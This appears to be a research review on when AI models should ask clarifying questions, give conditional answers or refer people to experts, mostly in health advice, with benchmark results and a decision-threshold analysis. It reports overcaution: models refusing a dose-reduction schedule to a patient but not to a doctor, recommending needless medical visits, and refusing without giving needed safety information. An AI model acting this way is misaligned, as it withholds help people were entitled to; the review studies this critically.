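Models often detect that something is missing without identifying what it is. When Huang and colleagues asked models how many more facts a logic problem needed, the models labelled only 0.6% of incomplete problems as complete. But they tended to underestimate how many facts were missing. When the correct answer was two, they gave a smaller number more than four times as often as a larger one.

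Choosing the right facts was harder still. No model picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or in more than 20% of problems with three. Telling the models how many facts they needed helped only a little. The models solved the problems when given the missing values, so most failures came from not finding the right information.

Huang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote before their first question. Models that mentioned the specific facts they needed were more likely to end up with enough information. Saying only that information was missing made almost no difference. Telling a model to "consider whether you have enough context" may therefore lead it to acknowledge uncertainty without asking a useful question.

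A test using scientific methods produced similar evidence. For *IdeaAMBIG*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 163 real gaps that people had encountered when trying to reproduce published methods, mostly in machine learning. The researchers rewrote each method as a description with one important gap. GPT-5.6-Sol then had to ask a question that would resolve the gap, or say which source to check. It succeeded in 13.6% of cases when it had to find the gap itself, and in 80.6% when the researchers told it what the gap was.

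Reluctance to ask cannot explain the lower figure, because the task required the model to ask for clarification. The scoring may have been strict, since a sensible question about a different part of the method did not count. However, the researchers checked their chosen gaps before making final corrections and found that 94.5% were valid and the most important gap in the description. In a separate task, the model only had to describe the gap, and it found the right one 40.5% of the time. When it also had to classify the type of gap, its success rate fell to 16.0%, so some of its difficulty came from the form of the task.

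Afane, Robitschek and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning When Not to Decide* that judging whether there is enough evidence for a conclusion is a core part of legal work. *LexPilot* (2026) tests models on consultations with members of the public about Chinese civil cases. One of its tests explicitly requires models to ask a clarifying question, which measures whether they can ask a good one separately from whether they decide to ask. A model that always follows this instruction may still ask about the wrong thing. Models passed if they asked at least one relevant, answerable question in two rounds. Claude Opus 5 did best, but failed in 25.83% of consultations.

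### Acting on an internal signal

A model's internal activity can contain information that does not appear in its answer. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) looks in this activity for a signal that a question is ambiguous, by comparing questions that lack details such as a time or place with complete ones. If the signal is reliable, developers could use it to trigger a clarifying question without retraining the model.

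In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from an open-weight model's internal activity whether a question could be answered. Classifiers trained on one set of incomplete maths problems also worked on another. Given one answerable and one unanswerable problem, they picked out the unanswerable one 77–97% of the time.

The signal was less useful in conversations where a user revealed the details of a task one message at a time. Classifiers trained on single questions typically indicated one or two messages too early that there was enough information. Classifiers trained on conversations ranked pairs correctly about 93% of the time. But a classifier that saw only the user's words did so 91% of the time, so the model's internal activity may have added little to the text.

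The researchers then made four models ask a question whenever the conversation classifier indicated a gap. A simulated user answered with details not yet revealed. Information was missing in 74–88% of the cases where the classifier triggered a question, compared with 54–58% when questions were triggered at random times.

| Model | Tasks solved normally | Asking when the classifier found a gap | Asking when a gap truly existed |
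|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.4% | 69.3% | 72.1% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 59.8% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 50.6% | 58.4% | 66.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 81.1% | 85.3% | 86.1% |

Asking for missing information clearly improved results for Granite and Gemma, made no clear difference for Ministral, and made Qwen's results worse. Qwen did worse than normal even when it asked at exactly the right times, so better detection alone would not have solved its problem. Kamiński and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difficulty to how models use the answers they receive. Having the models restate everything the user had said, and then give a final answer, worked better than the classifier for all four models, though only slightly for Ministral.

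This experiment probably understates the harm of answering too soon. The simulated users always went on to reveal the rest of the task, so the models had a chance to correct an early answer, but many real users, such as those in the HealthChat-11K logs, leave after the first reply.

### Separating the failures

Detecting a gap, judging whether it matters and acting on that judgement are different abilities, and most of these studies isolate only one or two of them. Su and Cardie compare detection with action but do not examine whether an ambiguity matters to the user. Sadi and colleagues observe only the action, so their results don't show whether a model that named a tribe noticed it was guessing. The paired test by Watanabe and colleagues isolates the judgement about what matters, because the model already has the information that both cases exist and has nobody to ask. Ma and colleagues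 isolate detection by telling the model about the gap in only one version of the task.

*InsufficiencyBench* tests whether a model answering questions about US law recognises that something is missing, identifies it and withholds a conclusion. Its 144 questions, based on 58 originals, each omit an important legal fact. None of the medical studies described here tests all three steps on the same patient's message, so it is unknown how much false reassurance comes from failure at each step. The expected benefit of telling a model to ask for missing information is therefore limited, because the instruction mainly helps a model that has already identified the right gap.

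## Asking, answering conditionally or sending the person to an expert

A model that has identified which missing fact matters still has to decide what to do about it. The model could ask the woman with the sudden headache how quickly the pain peaked. It could tell her to call an ambulance if the pain peaked within seconds, and to see her doctor otherwise. Or it could send her to a doctor without going into the details. Asking relies on the model to pick the right question, a conditional answer relies on the woman to judge which case is hers, and a referral relies on the doctor to find out the missing details.

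### Asking first

Experts usually take responsibility for finding out what they need to know. Bean and colleagues argue that chatbots advising patients will need to do the same, because patients may not know which symptoms are important. Someone who has never heard of a subarachnoid haemorrhage has no reason to mention how quickly a headache began.

A second reason to ask, given by Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) in *MedRedFlag*, is that people often arrive with their own explanation. In one example, someone finds a small bump under the armpit and asks about the best treatments for lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. A reply that lists chemotherapy and radiation skips the step where a doctor would find out more about the bump.

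But questions take time and effort, and a delay of even a few minutes may harm someone having a stroke. Some people will give up before the model has told them anything useful. Supporters of asking can reply that a model can give safety advice while it asks, and that it needn't ask anything when it already has enough information to answer. In other cases, whether a question is worth the delay depends on how much harm a missed danger or a false alarm would do.

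Even people don't always ask for clarification first. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in the building game Minecraft where one player described a structure and another built it. Players asked 182 clarifying questions and made 218 requests for confirmation. They often asked about the task, such as what colour the blocks should be or which way they should face, but almost never asked what an ambiguous phrase like "the red end" referred to. Of 40 ambiguous references, only one came close to anything a player later asked about.

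Language models tended to do the opposite, asking more questions about ambiguous phrases and fewer about the task. Llama 3.3 asked about 5 of the 16 ambiguous references to things in the game world, while the human players asked about none. The models had an added reason to ask, because their instructions required a question whenever something might be unclear. They were also older open models.

The players usually placed the blocks and then asked "like that?" This works in a building game because the partner sees the result at once and can easily correct it. Even there it sometimes failed, as when one player guessed what "the same thing on the other side" meant and had to redo much of the work. Guessing and then checking is a poor model for health advice because a person who acts on a wrong medical answer may not get a second attempt.

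### How far omitted information explains the Oxford results

Asking can recover only the facts that people leave out, so its value depends on how much those omissions matter. Some of the best evidence comes from a study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever sources they would normally use at home. Each participant worked through one or two of ten medical scenarios, naming the conditions they considered relevant and choosing one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

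When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot as among people using the models.

The conversation logs help to show where the fall happened.

| How often a relevant condition appears | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average |
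|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Model's messages to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 68.6% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the figure was about 26 percentage points lower when the model talked to a participant than when it worked alone. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, so more than half of the total loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

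Omitted information probably explains part of the first 26 points. In 9 of the 30 sampled conversations, the opening message was incomplete and the participant never mentioned further symptoms. Other things also went wrong at this stage. In two conversations, the model fixed on a single incidental term, which in one case was "Saudi Arabia". Several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model could usefully say. Two models started with a correct answer but added wrong ones after the participant gave more details.

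Omissions may also have contributed to the later loss. A model given only some of the facts might mention the right condition as one possibility among several, and the participant could easily overlook it. Bean and colleagues did not vary how much participants told the models, so their study does not show how much of the fall was due to omissions. A direct test would give the model the full scenario before the participant typed anything, and any fall that remained would have another cause.

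Better questions would not have solved everything, because participants were poor at telling the models' good suggestions from the bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions and were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%.

The fall was smaller for the choice of action because the models started from a lower level. They chose the right action in 56.3% of cases on their own, while participants using them did so in less than 44.2%, much like the group without a chatbot. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, so the chatbots can't be the only cause of that error, but they did little to correct it.

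All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Breda and colleagues' trial with Fitbit users provides more direct evidence that asking helps. In that trial, chatbots that drew out more information gave more accurate diagnoses.

### Answering conditionally

A conditional answer gives the person something to act on straight away. More than half of the conversations in HealthChat-11K ended after one exchange. Some of those people may have left because they had what they needed, but a model that had replied only with a question would have given them no advice.

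Conditional answers also let people keep details to themselves. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, strongly object to giving AI companies information about a person's mental health. Someone who reads "if you take an antidepressant, check with a pharmacist first" can follow that advice without telling the model anything. Models already answer this way often. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found conditions in 60% of free-text triage replies.

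But every condition makes the reply longer, and the most important step can get lost. Sambara and colleagues studied a similar problem with false assumptions. They collected 1,103 questions from a medical forum on Reddit, each of which had led a clinician to correct a false or unsafe assumption instead of simply answering. They then gave 100 of the questions to five models and checked whether each reply corrected any of the false assumptions and whether it still gave the advice the person had asked for.

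| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Still gave the requested advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma-27b | 71% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 74% |

At least 61 of GPT-5's 100 replies must have done both. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin writes that she stubbed her toe and it is now all red. She thinks it has a splinter in it and asks how to get the splinter out. People with diabetes can develop serious foot infections quickly, so she needs someone to examine the toe immediately. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, swollen or warm, and then explained how to do it.

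GPT-5 phrased its warning as a condition, although the woman had already said that her toe was red. A conditional answer was the wrong choice because nothing she could add would have made removing the splinter at home a good idea.

Physicians on the team concluded that the rest of the reply frequently "drowned out" the correction. They based this on ten GPT-5 replies, and in three of them the correction took up no more than 5% of the text. The conclusion is plausible, but ten replies are too few to reliably estimate how often this happens. The 73% figure is based on more data, but it includes any reply that gave the requested advice, even one that also recommended going to hospital. The researchers did not measure what people do after reading such replies.

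Listing the false assumptions in the prompt helped the models only partly. GPT-5 then corrected at least one every time but still gave the requested advice in 60% of its replies. Claude Opus 4.5 gave it in 33%, the lowest rate of any model.

A defender of conditional answers could say that these faults come from the answer's length and order. A short reply can put the emergency first and use signs that people can check, such as whether they can lift both arms. It can also include "If you can't tell, call an ambulance", which would cover the person whose arm feels slightly heavy.

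The Oxford participants had difficulty choosing among suggested conditions, which suggests a risk in any reply that leaves the last step to the user. Checking for a symptom is probably easier than picking a diagnosis, but neither Bean and colleagues nor Sambara and colleagues tested short conditional answers of this kind.

### Sending the person to an expert

A referral sends the person to someone who can take blood, press on a painful abdomen or listen to their lungs, which a chatbot can't do. A more general argument for referral, which Guo and colleagues describe but reject, is that too much caution does less harm overall because the consequences of too little are worse.

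Guo and colleagues object that needless caution can seriously harm people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. It may lead them to check their symptoms repeatedly or have tests they don't need. Citing earlier studies, they say that 30–50% of people who research health questions online already have health anxiety.

In one of Guo and colleagues' test questions, a person says that a dog passed very close to them on the road, isn't sure whether it touched them, and asks whether to worry about rabies. Gemini 2.5 Flash advised treating any skin that might have been exposed and contacting medical authorities right away. GPT-5 and a Qwen model replied that the risk was very low, which the researchers consider correct. The missing fact does not justify a referral, because the risk hardly depends on whether the dog brushed against the person.

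The other two policies, asking and answering conditionally, could also go wrong here. A question such as "Are you sure it didn't touch you?" might strengthen the doubt that troubles the person. Guo and colleagues also criticise a conditional reply that Gemini gave to someone who feared a brain infection from shower water. The reply described the risk as extremely low but included advice to monitor for symptoms and get medical attention immediately if any appeared.

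The evidence is thin. Guo and colleagues put 21 questions to three chatbots in August 2025. Two members of the team who have or have had OCD supplied the concerns behind the questions, and one of them labelled the replies. By that person's labels, Gemini recommended unnecessary medical visits in 11 replies, GPT-5 in 4 and Qwen in none.

Guo and colleagues object that the argument about overall harm treats the distress of vulnerable people as acceptable. They also believe that models can reassure anxious users without becoming less careful with everyone else, because the wording of a question often reveals anxiety. That is hard to accept as a general rule, since anxious people have heart attacks too. They acknowledge that a system with limited ability to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones needs a cautious threshold to avoid missing danger, and so raises more false alarms. Their proposal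 depends on models getting better at telling these cases apart.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) looks at people for whom the usual referral has already failed. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 medical scenarios and collected ten replies to each scenario from each of six models, 3,600 in all. In one scenario, a patient has taken the sedative alprazolam three times a day for three years and has ten days of pills left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, a new one has no appointment for six weeks, and the family doctor won't prescribe the drug. The patient asks for a schedule for reducing the dose.

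In an earlier run that Gringras examined closely, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule in all five replies, though it explained the danger of stopping and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same situation, the model gave a schedule all five times.

Gringras compared AI models' replies to patients' and doctors' versions of 22 scenarios. Two other models scored how much harm each reply could do by leaving something out, on a scale from 0 to 4. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 scored replies to patients 0.38 points worse than replies to doctors, and Gemini 3 Flash scored them 0.22 points worse. These averages cover five models and exclude GPT-5.2, which returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions.

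Gringras also listed the actions that a good reply to each scenario should contain. For actions that safety training might discourage, such as giving a dosing schedule, the models scored 68.9% with patients and 82.0% with doctors. For other actions, the scores were almost equal, at 71.2% and 72.9%. This suggests that the models withheld particular kinds of information from patients, although the paired questions also differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail.

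The scorers disagreed about which models were responsible for the gap. Claude's scores showed a gap of 0.65 points in its own replies, but Gemini's showed only 0.06 for Claude and the largest gap, 0.83, for Llama 4. They disagreed partly about whether a referral counts as help. Gemini's instructions capped the score at 1 if a reply offered at least one practical way forward, and the alprazolam patient had not ruled out an emergency department. Two physicians who followed the same instructions agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. The schedule wasn't clearly the safer answer, since Gringras's own reference answer treats it as an incomplete stopgap because ten days is too short for a full reduction.

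These numbers don't measure how common needless referral is in ordinary use. Gringras chose situations where caution conflicts with good care, and kept only those that made at least four models cautious in early tests. The alprazolam patient's question is also unusually complete, since it gives the dose, the remaining supply and the obstacles to getting help.

Six of the 60 scenarios are controls, where Gringras considers caution correct. One is a request for an insulin dose that leaves out the patient's correction factor, which is how far one unit of insulin lowers their blood sugar. So *IatroBench* is good evidence against sending people back to experts they have said they can't reach, but it doesn't support guessing when a necessary fact is missing. Even in the controls, simply turning the person away was a poor answer. Llama 4 scored 3 out of 4 for omission in all ten control replies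 that Gringras kept from the earlier run, usually because it refused without giving the information the person needed to stay safe.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) found that omissions account for most of the potential harm from AI recommendations to physicians. That is no reason to refer people to experts less often, because failing to refer someone is also an omission.

A vague referral can even reassure the person. In the legal paper *Defensive AI*, Gringras imagines a woman with persistent headaches, problems with her side vision and unexplained weight loss. A chatbot tells her that headaches are common, that screens cause eye strain, and that she might see her doctor if the symptoms continue. She may have a pituitary tumour and urgently needs a scan. Gringras argues that the reply makes her less likely to see a doctor than no reply at all, because it removes the worry that would have made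 her go. The paper does not measure this effect, but a chatbot can easily avoid the problem by saying how soon to see a doctor and which symptom makes the visit urgent.

### What developers tell their models to do

Developers' published guidance relies heavily on the model's judgement. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions so they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

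Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes two parts of the revision that bear on missing context. Honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. For instance, a model that remembers that a user has diabetes may not need to ask about it.

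The discussion of risks in an earlier version, from October 2025, called for the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). It gave the example of an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes every file.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) discussed underspecified instructions mainly for agents. OpenAI expected agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects. That is reasonable when an agent can limit or undo what it does, as the Minecraft players could, but a chatbot can't control what a person does with medical advice.

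In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI's general approach to asking has probably not changed much. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the models people currently use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

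Anthropic's published position, as Gringras summarises it, is that helpfulness takes priority over harmlessness when withholding help would cause harm. This principle counts against a bare refusal, but it doesn't settle what Claude should have told the alprazolam patient. The patient could have a seizure if Claude refuses to give a schedule and they don't find a prescriber in time, or if they follow a ten-day schedule that is too short.

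## How unequal error costs decide between answering and asking

The better reply to the alprazolam patient depends on how likely each bad outcome is and how much harm it would do. With estimates of both, a simple calculation from decision theory shows whether a model should reassure, refer or ask another question first.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a model must either reassure someone or refer them to a doctor. Let *p* be the probability that something is seriously wrong, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a needless referral.

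- Reassuring costs *pM* on average, because it does harm only if there is a problem.
- Referring costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, because it is wasted only if there is no problem.

Referring is better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, so the model should refer when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which is 50% if the two errors are equally costly. If *F* is 4 and *M* is 100, the threshold falls to 4/104, or 3.8%, and the model should refer many people who are probably well. Only the ratio of the costs affects the threshold, so the unit can be money, hours or a measure of health.

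The rule has been in use for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1975) gave doctors a formula for the probability of disease above which treatment is worthwhile, 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating an ill person and *H* is the net harm of treating a well one. Replacing *B* with *M* and *H* with *F* gives the formula above.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, had already worked out a similar rule for machines that can decline to classify a doubtful pattern. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes it, the machine should abstain when the expected cost of its best guess is greater than the cost of abstaining. If a wrong guess costs 10 and abstaining costs 1, the machine should guess only when its chance of error is below 10%. Abstaining has a fixed cost in this rule, but the benefit of a clarifying question is harder to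 calculate because it depends on what the person might answer.

### What a question is worth

The value of information is the expected reduction in the cost of error from learning a fact before deciding. Let *C*(*p*) be the cost of the better choice at probability *p*, which is the smaller of *pM* and (1 − *p*)*F*. Each possible answer *y* has a probability P(*y*) and would change the probability of a problem to *p*ᵧ. The value of the question is then

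*C*(*p*) − Σ P(*y*) *C*(*p*ᵧ).

The model should ask a question when its value outweighs its drawbacks, including the time it takes the person and any harm from the delay. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same advice, even if the answer would reveal a lot about the person.

The three cases below all use *F* = 4 and a yes-or-no question about a warning sign. The answer is 90% sensitive and 90% specific, as in the base-rate example.

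| | 2% risk, *M* = 100 | 2% risk, *M* = 10 | 30% risk, *M* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | 3.8% | 28.6% | 3.8% |
| Best choice without asking | Reassure | Reassure | Refer |
| Expected cost without asking | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| Risk after "yes" | 15.5%: refer | 15.5%: reassure | 79.4%: refer |
| Risk after "no" | 0.2%: reassure | 0.2%: reassure | 4.5%: refer |
| Expected cost after asking | 0.59 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
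| Value of the question | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 200 of 10,000 people are ill, each missed illness costs 100, and each needless referral costs 4. Reassuring everyone costs 2.00 per person, and referring everyone costs 3.92. If the model asks a question first, it refers the 180 ill people and 980 well people who answer "yes". The 980 needless referrals cost 3,920, and missing the 20 ill people who answer "no" costs 2,000. The total is 5,920, or 0.59 per person, which is 1.41 less than reassuring everyone. The model should therefore ask if the question costs less than 1.41 per person, about a third of the cost of a needless referral.

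When the initial risk is 2% and a miss would do little harm (*M* = 10), even a "yes" leaves the risk well below the 28.6% threshold. The model should therefore reassure the person without asking, even though a relevant fact is missing.

When the risk is 30% and a miss would be serious, the model should refer at once. Even if the user answered "no" to its question, the risk would fall only to 4.5%, still above the 3.8% threshold, so asking would only cause delay.

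*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes the same pattern with two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test. For the warning-sign question with *M* = 100, the range where asking is worthwhile is 0.4% to 26.5% if the cost of asking is zero, and 1.0% to 22.8% if it is 0.5.

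### More questions, vaguer answers and conditional advice

Judging questions one at a time can be misleading. In the 30% case, the first question has no value alone, but two independent "no" answers would lower the risk to about 0.5%, far below the threshold. Asking the second question only after a "no" to the first would reduce the expected cost from 2.80 to 0.83, which is worthwhile if each question costs less than about 1.19.

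Real answers also carry more detail than "yes" or "no". In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan shows that treating test results as yes-or-no with fixed accuracy makes the threshold method recommend too little testing. Someone asked how quickly a headache peaked might say "over a whole day" or "I'm not sure", and the first is stronger evidence against a bleed. In the 30% case, an answer 20 times as common among well people as among ill people would lower the risk to 2.1%, and the model could then reassure the user.

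The same arithmetic can compare asking with a conditional answer, which leaves the person to check for the warning sign. Suppose people applying the advice on their own get this right only 80% of the time, whether they are ill or well. With a 2% risk and *M* = 100, the conditional answer would cost 1.18 on average. Asking would cost 0.59 plus the cost of the question, so it would be better only if the question cost less than 0.59.

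That advantage shrinks when people leave without replying. If everyone who leaves stays at home, their expected cost is the same as if the model had reassured them. Even if the question itself adds no cost, asking does worse than the conditional answer once more than about 42% of people leave. The share of people who would leave is unknown.

### Methods that calculate when to ask

Researchers have started to build this calculation into AI systems. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does so without retraining the models. Before each turn, the language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and proposes a few questions. It then simulates the possible replies to each question and estimates how they would change its probabilities and how much that would improve its final choice. If the improvement from the best question outweighs the burden of asking it, the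 model asks it and repeats the process. Otherwise it gives its answer.

The experiments used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. Two were guessing games. In one, the model earned a reward of 1 for identifying one of 100 animals. In the other, it earned a reward of 10 for identifying one of 15 diseases from real patient conversations. The other two tasks were choosing a flight for someone whose preferences were partly hidden and shopping online from a request with details removed. The experiments compared the method with asking no questions, asking a fixed number, telling the model to ask when needed, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a set level.

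Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the disease game, GPT-4.1 was right 6% of the time without questions, 65% of the time when it asked until it was 90% confident, and 78% of the time after about eight questions chosen by the method. In one example, the model stopped asking under the confidence rule and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, while under the new method it kept asking and correctly diagnosed constipation. When the game was only about animals, the model stopped sooner under the new method than under the confidence rule.

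The largest reported gain, 1.36 points, calls for caution. It comes from Gemini's combined score on the guessing games, which amounts to ten animal games and one diagnosis and has a maximum of 20 before the cost of questions. With each question costing 0.05, Gemini scored 5.01 with the method and 3.65 with the best alternative. But a second table in the paper gives 4.05 and 3.79 for the same model, games and question cost, a gain of 0.26. When questions cost 0.10 or more, the method did worse than the best alternative, and at 0.20 asking nothing would have been better.

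*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) presents a related method called REVOIR. The model lists several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then estimates how good its best reply would be now and after a clarifying question, and compares the two. Users can set the penalty for asking questions, for example by allowing a certain number of words before the penalty begins to rise.

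One of the two tests had the model prepare meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat a policy of always asking by about six percentage points.

The other test used 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. Choosing the clarifying questions that would most reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's, but with GPT-5.4-mini it took 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions when the first answer was final. Reducing uncertainty about what the user meant did not always improve the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased,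 so longer reasoning did not replace an explicit calculation.

REVOIR accounts for the possibility that a user will correct a wrong answer. When corrections were possible, a small Llama model using REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall. An easy correction in effect lowers *M*, which is why guessing and then checking suited the Minecraft players.

Both studies support calculating the value of a question, but neither compares the harm of a missed emergency with that of a false alarm. In Dong and colleagues' disease game, every wrong diagnosis scored zero, so mistaking a dangerous illness for a harmless one was no worse than the reverse. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used simulated users. They also acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it could miss the benefit of asking two questions in the 30% case.

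### What doing nothing costs

*First, do NOHARM* provides evidence on what happens when nobody acts, which makes it easier to judge how serious a missed problem is. It uses 100 cases based on questions that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated thousands of possible actions by how much harm would result from taking an unsuitable one or omitting a suitable one. The benchmark counts an error as severe only if all three raters rated it severe.

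Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Following an AI system's recommendations could have done so in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, so every system did better than doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

The 37% comes from cases that a doctor had already found difficult enough to send to a specialist and that the research team picked for their clinical significance, so it doesn't measure the risk an ordinary user faces. The scoring may also overstate omissions, because it often counted an action as missing when the reply only implied it. Many omissions involved counselling or follow-up. The results support weighting missed problems heavily, but they don't show how often models wrongly reassure people.

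They also don't show that acting is always safer. One patient with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to a cancer drug infusion and wanted to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended another infusion with extra precautions. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and urgently involving an allergy specialist. The benchmark scored GPT-5.5's answer as free of errors.

The benchmark has its own cost ratio, in which a moderate harm counts 8 times as much as a mild one and a severe harm 24 times as much. The researchers chose these weights because the ranking of models stayed stable under them. The raters ignored financial costs and strain on the health system, which make up much of *F*, so the weights are useful for comparing models on harm to patients but not for setting a threshold for referral.

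### Who sets the costs

A model's advice implies a cost ratio, even if nobody stated one. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured these ratios using the cases from the ChatGPT Health test. They asked a model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, whether the patient should go to the emergency room, yes or no. The probability at which its answers changed from no to yes was its threshold, which gave its ratio of *M* to *F*.

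The ratios varied widely between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model. Someone who uses a model's default setting therefore accepts a value judgement they cannot see. Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio is right for everyone, and a system should either ask about priorities or use a clearly stated default that favours safety.

They also tried stating in the prompt how many times worse a missed emergency was than a needless visit. GPT-5.4 followed this ratio closely even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction, but by less than the ratio called for. GPT-5-mini barely responded without much reasoning. With high reasoning, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly half when it was told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, and it made no more needless referrals.

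Yamin and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT Health missed emergencies largely because of how it weighed misses against false alarms, since GPT-5-mini, the model believed to power it, ranked patients well by risk. That is plausible, but their main analysis relies on the same four emergency cases as the original test. ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false alarm rate, so changing the threshold for calling a case an emergency would not have fixed the whole problem.

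Some benchmark designers set the ratio between error penalties themselves. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* gives a penalty of 7 for missing a serious case and 1 for escalating a harmless one, which implies that a model should escalate when the probability of a serious case is above 12.5%. A model that escalates every case scores 42.7 out of 100 even if it always names the right danger, while the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 73.5. The company builds clinical software, so it has an interest in how such tools are judged.

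The mix of patients matters as much as the penalty ratio. The leaderboard gives serious and harmless cases equal weight, so the average penalty per person is 0.5 for escalating everyone and 3.5 for reassuring everyone. If only 2% of people were seriously ill, those averages would be 0.98 and 0.14. A model that does well on the leaderboard could therefore be far too cautious for the public.

The decision to ask often doesn't require exact costs. With a 2% risk, *F* = 4 and no cost to asking, the question is worthwhile for any *M* between about 22 and 1,760. Two people whose estimates of how bad a missed illness is differ by a factor of 80 could therefore both conclude that the model should ask. Above that range, even a "no" would not justify reassurance, so the model would refer everyone.

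### When the probabilities are wrong

All these calculations depend on the model's estimate of *p*. With *M* = 100, if the true risk is 10% but the model estimates 2%, it will reassure people at an expected cost of 10.00, when referring them would have an expected cost of 3.60.

A wrong estimate can also hide the need for a question. If a model treats an unmentioned symptom as absent, it already gives "no" a high probability, so it will calculate that asking has almost no value. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

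Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which could mean requiring stronger evidence for "nothing is wrong" than for "see a doctor".

Yamin and colleagues found that most of their models gave poorly calibrated probabilities but still ranked patients well. As a partial remedy, they choose the threshold using cases that experts have reviewed. Suppose about 4% of the patients a model rates at 20% risk turn out to need emergency care. With *F* = 4 and *M* = 100, referral is worthwhile above a true risk of about 3.8%, so the hospital should refer at a stated risk of about 20%. This threshold works only while the model's errors stay the same,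 so the hospital would need to recheck it when the patients or the model change.

Such a threshold can fail when a model's confidence scores were adjusted using different questions from those it is answering. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) adjusted the confidence scores of small open models on trivia questions and let them answer only above a set level. At a 50% threshold, this worked better than just offering the models the option to abstain, provided the adjustment used the same kind of questions as the test. At a 75% threshold, it did worse than offering that option when Moon made the adjustment on one trivia dataset and applied it to another.

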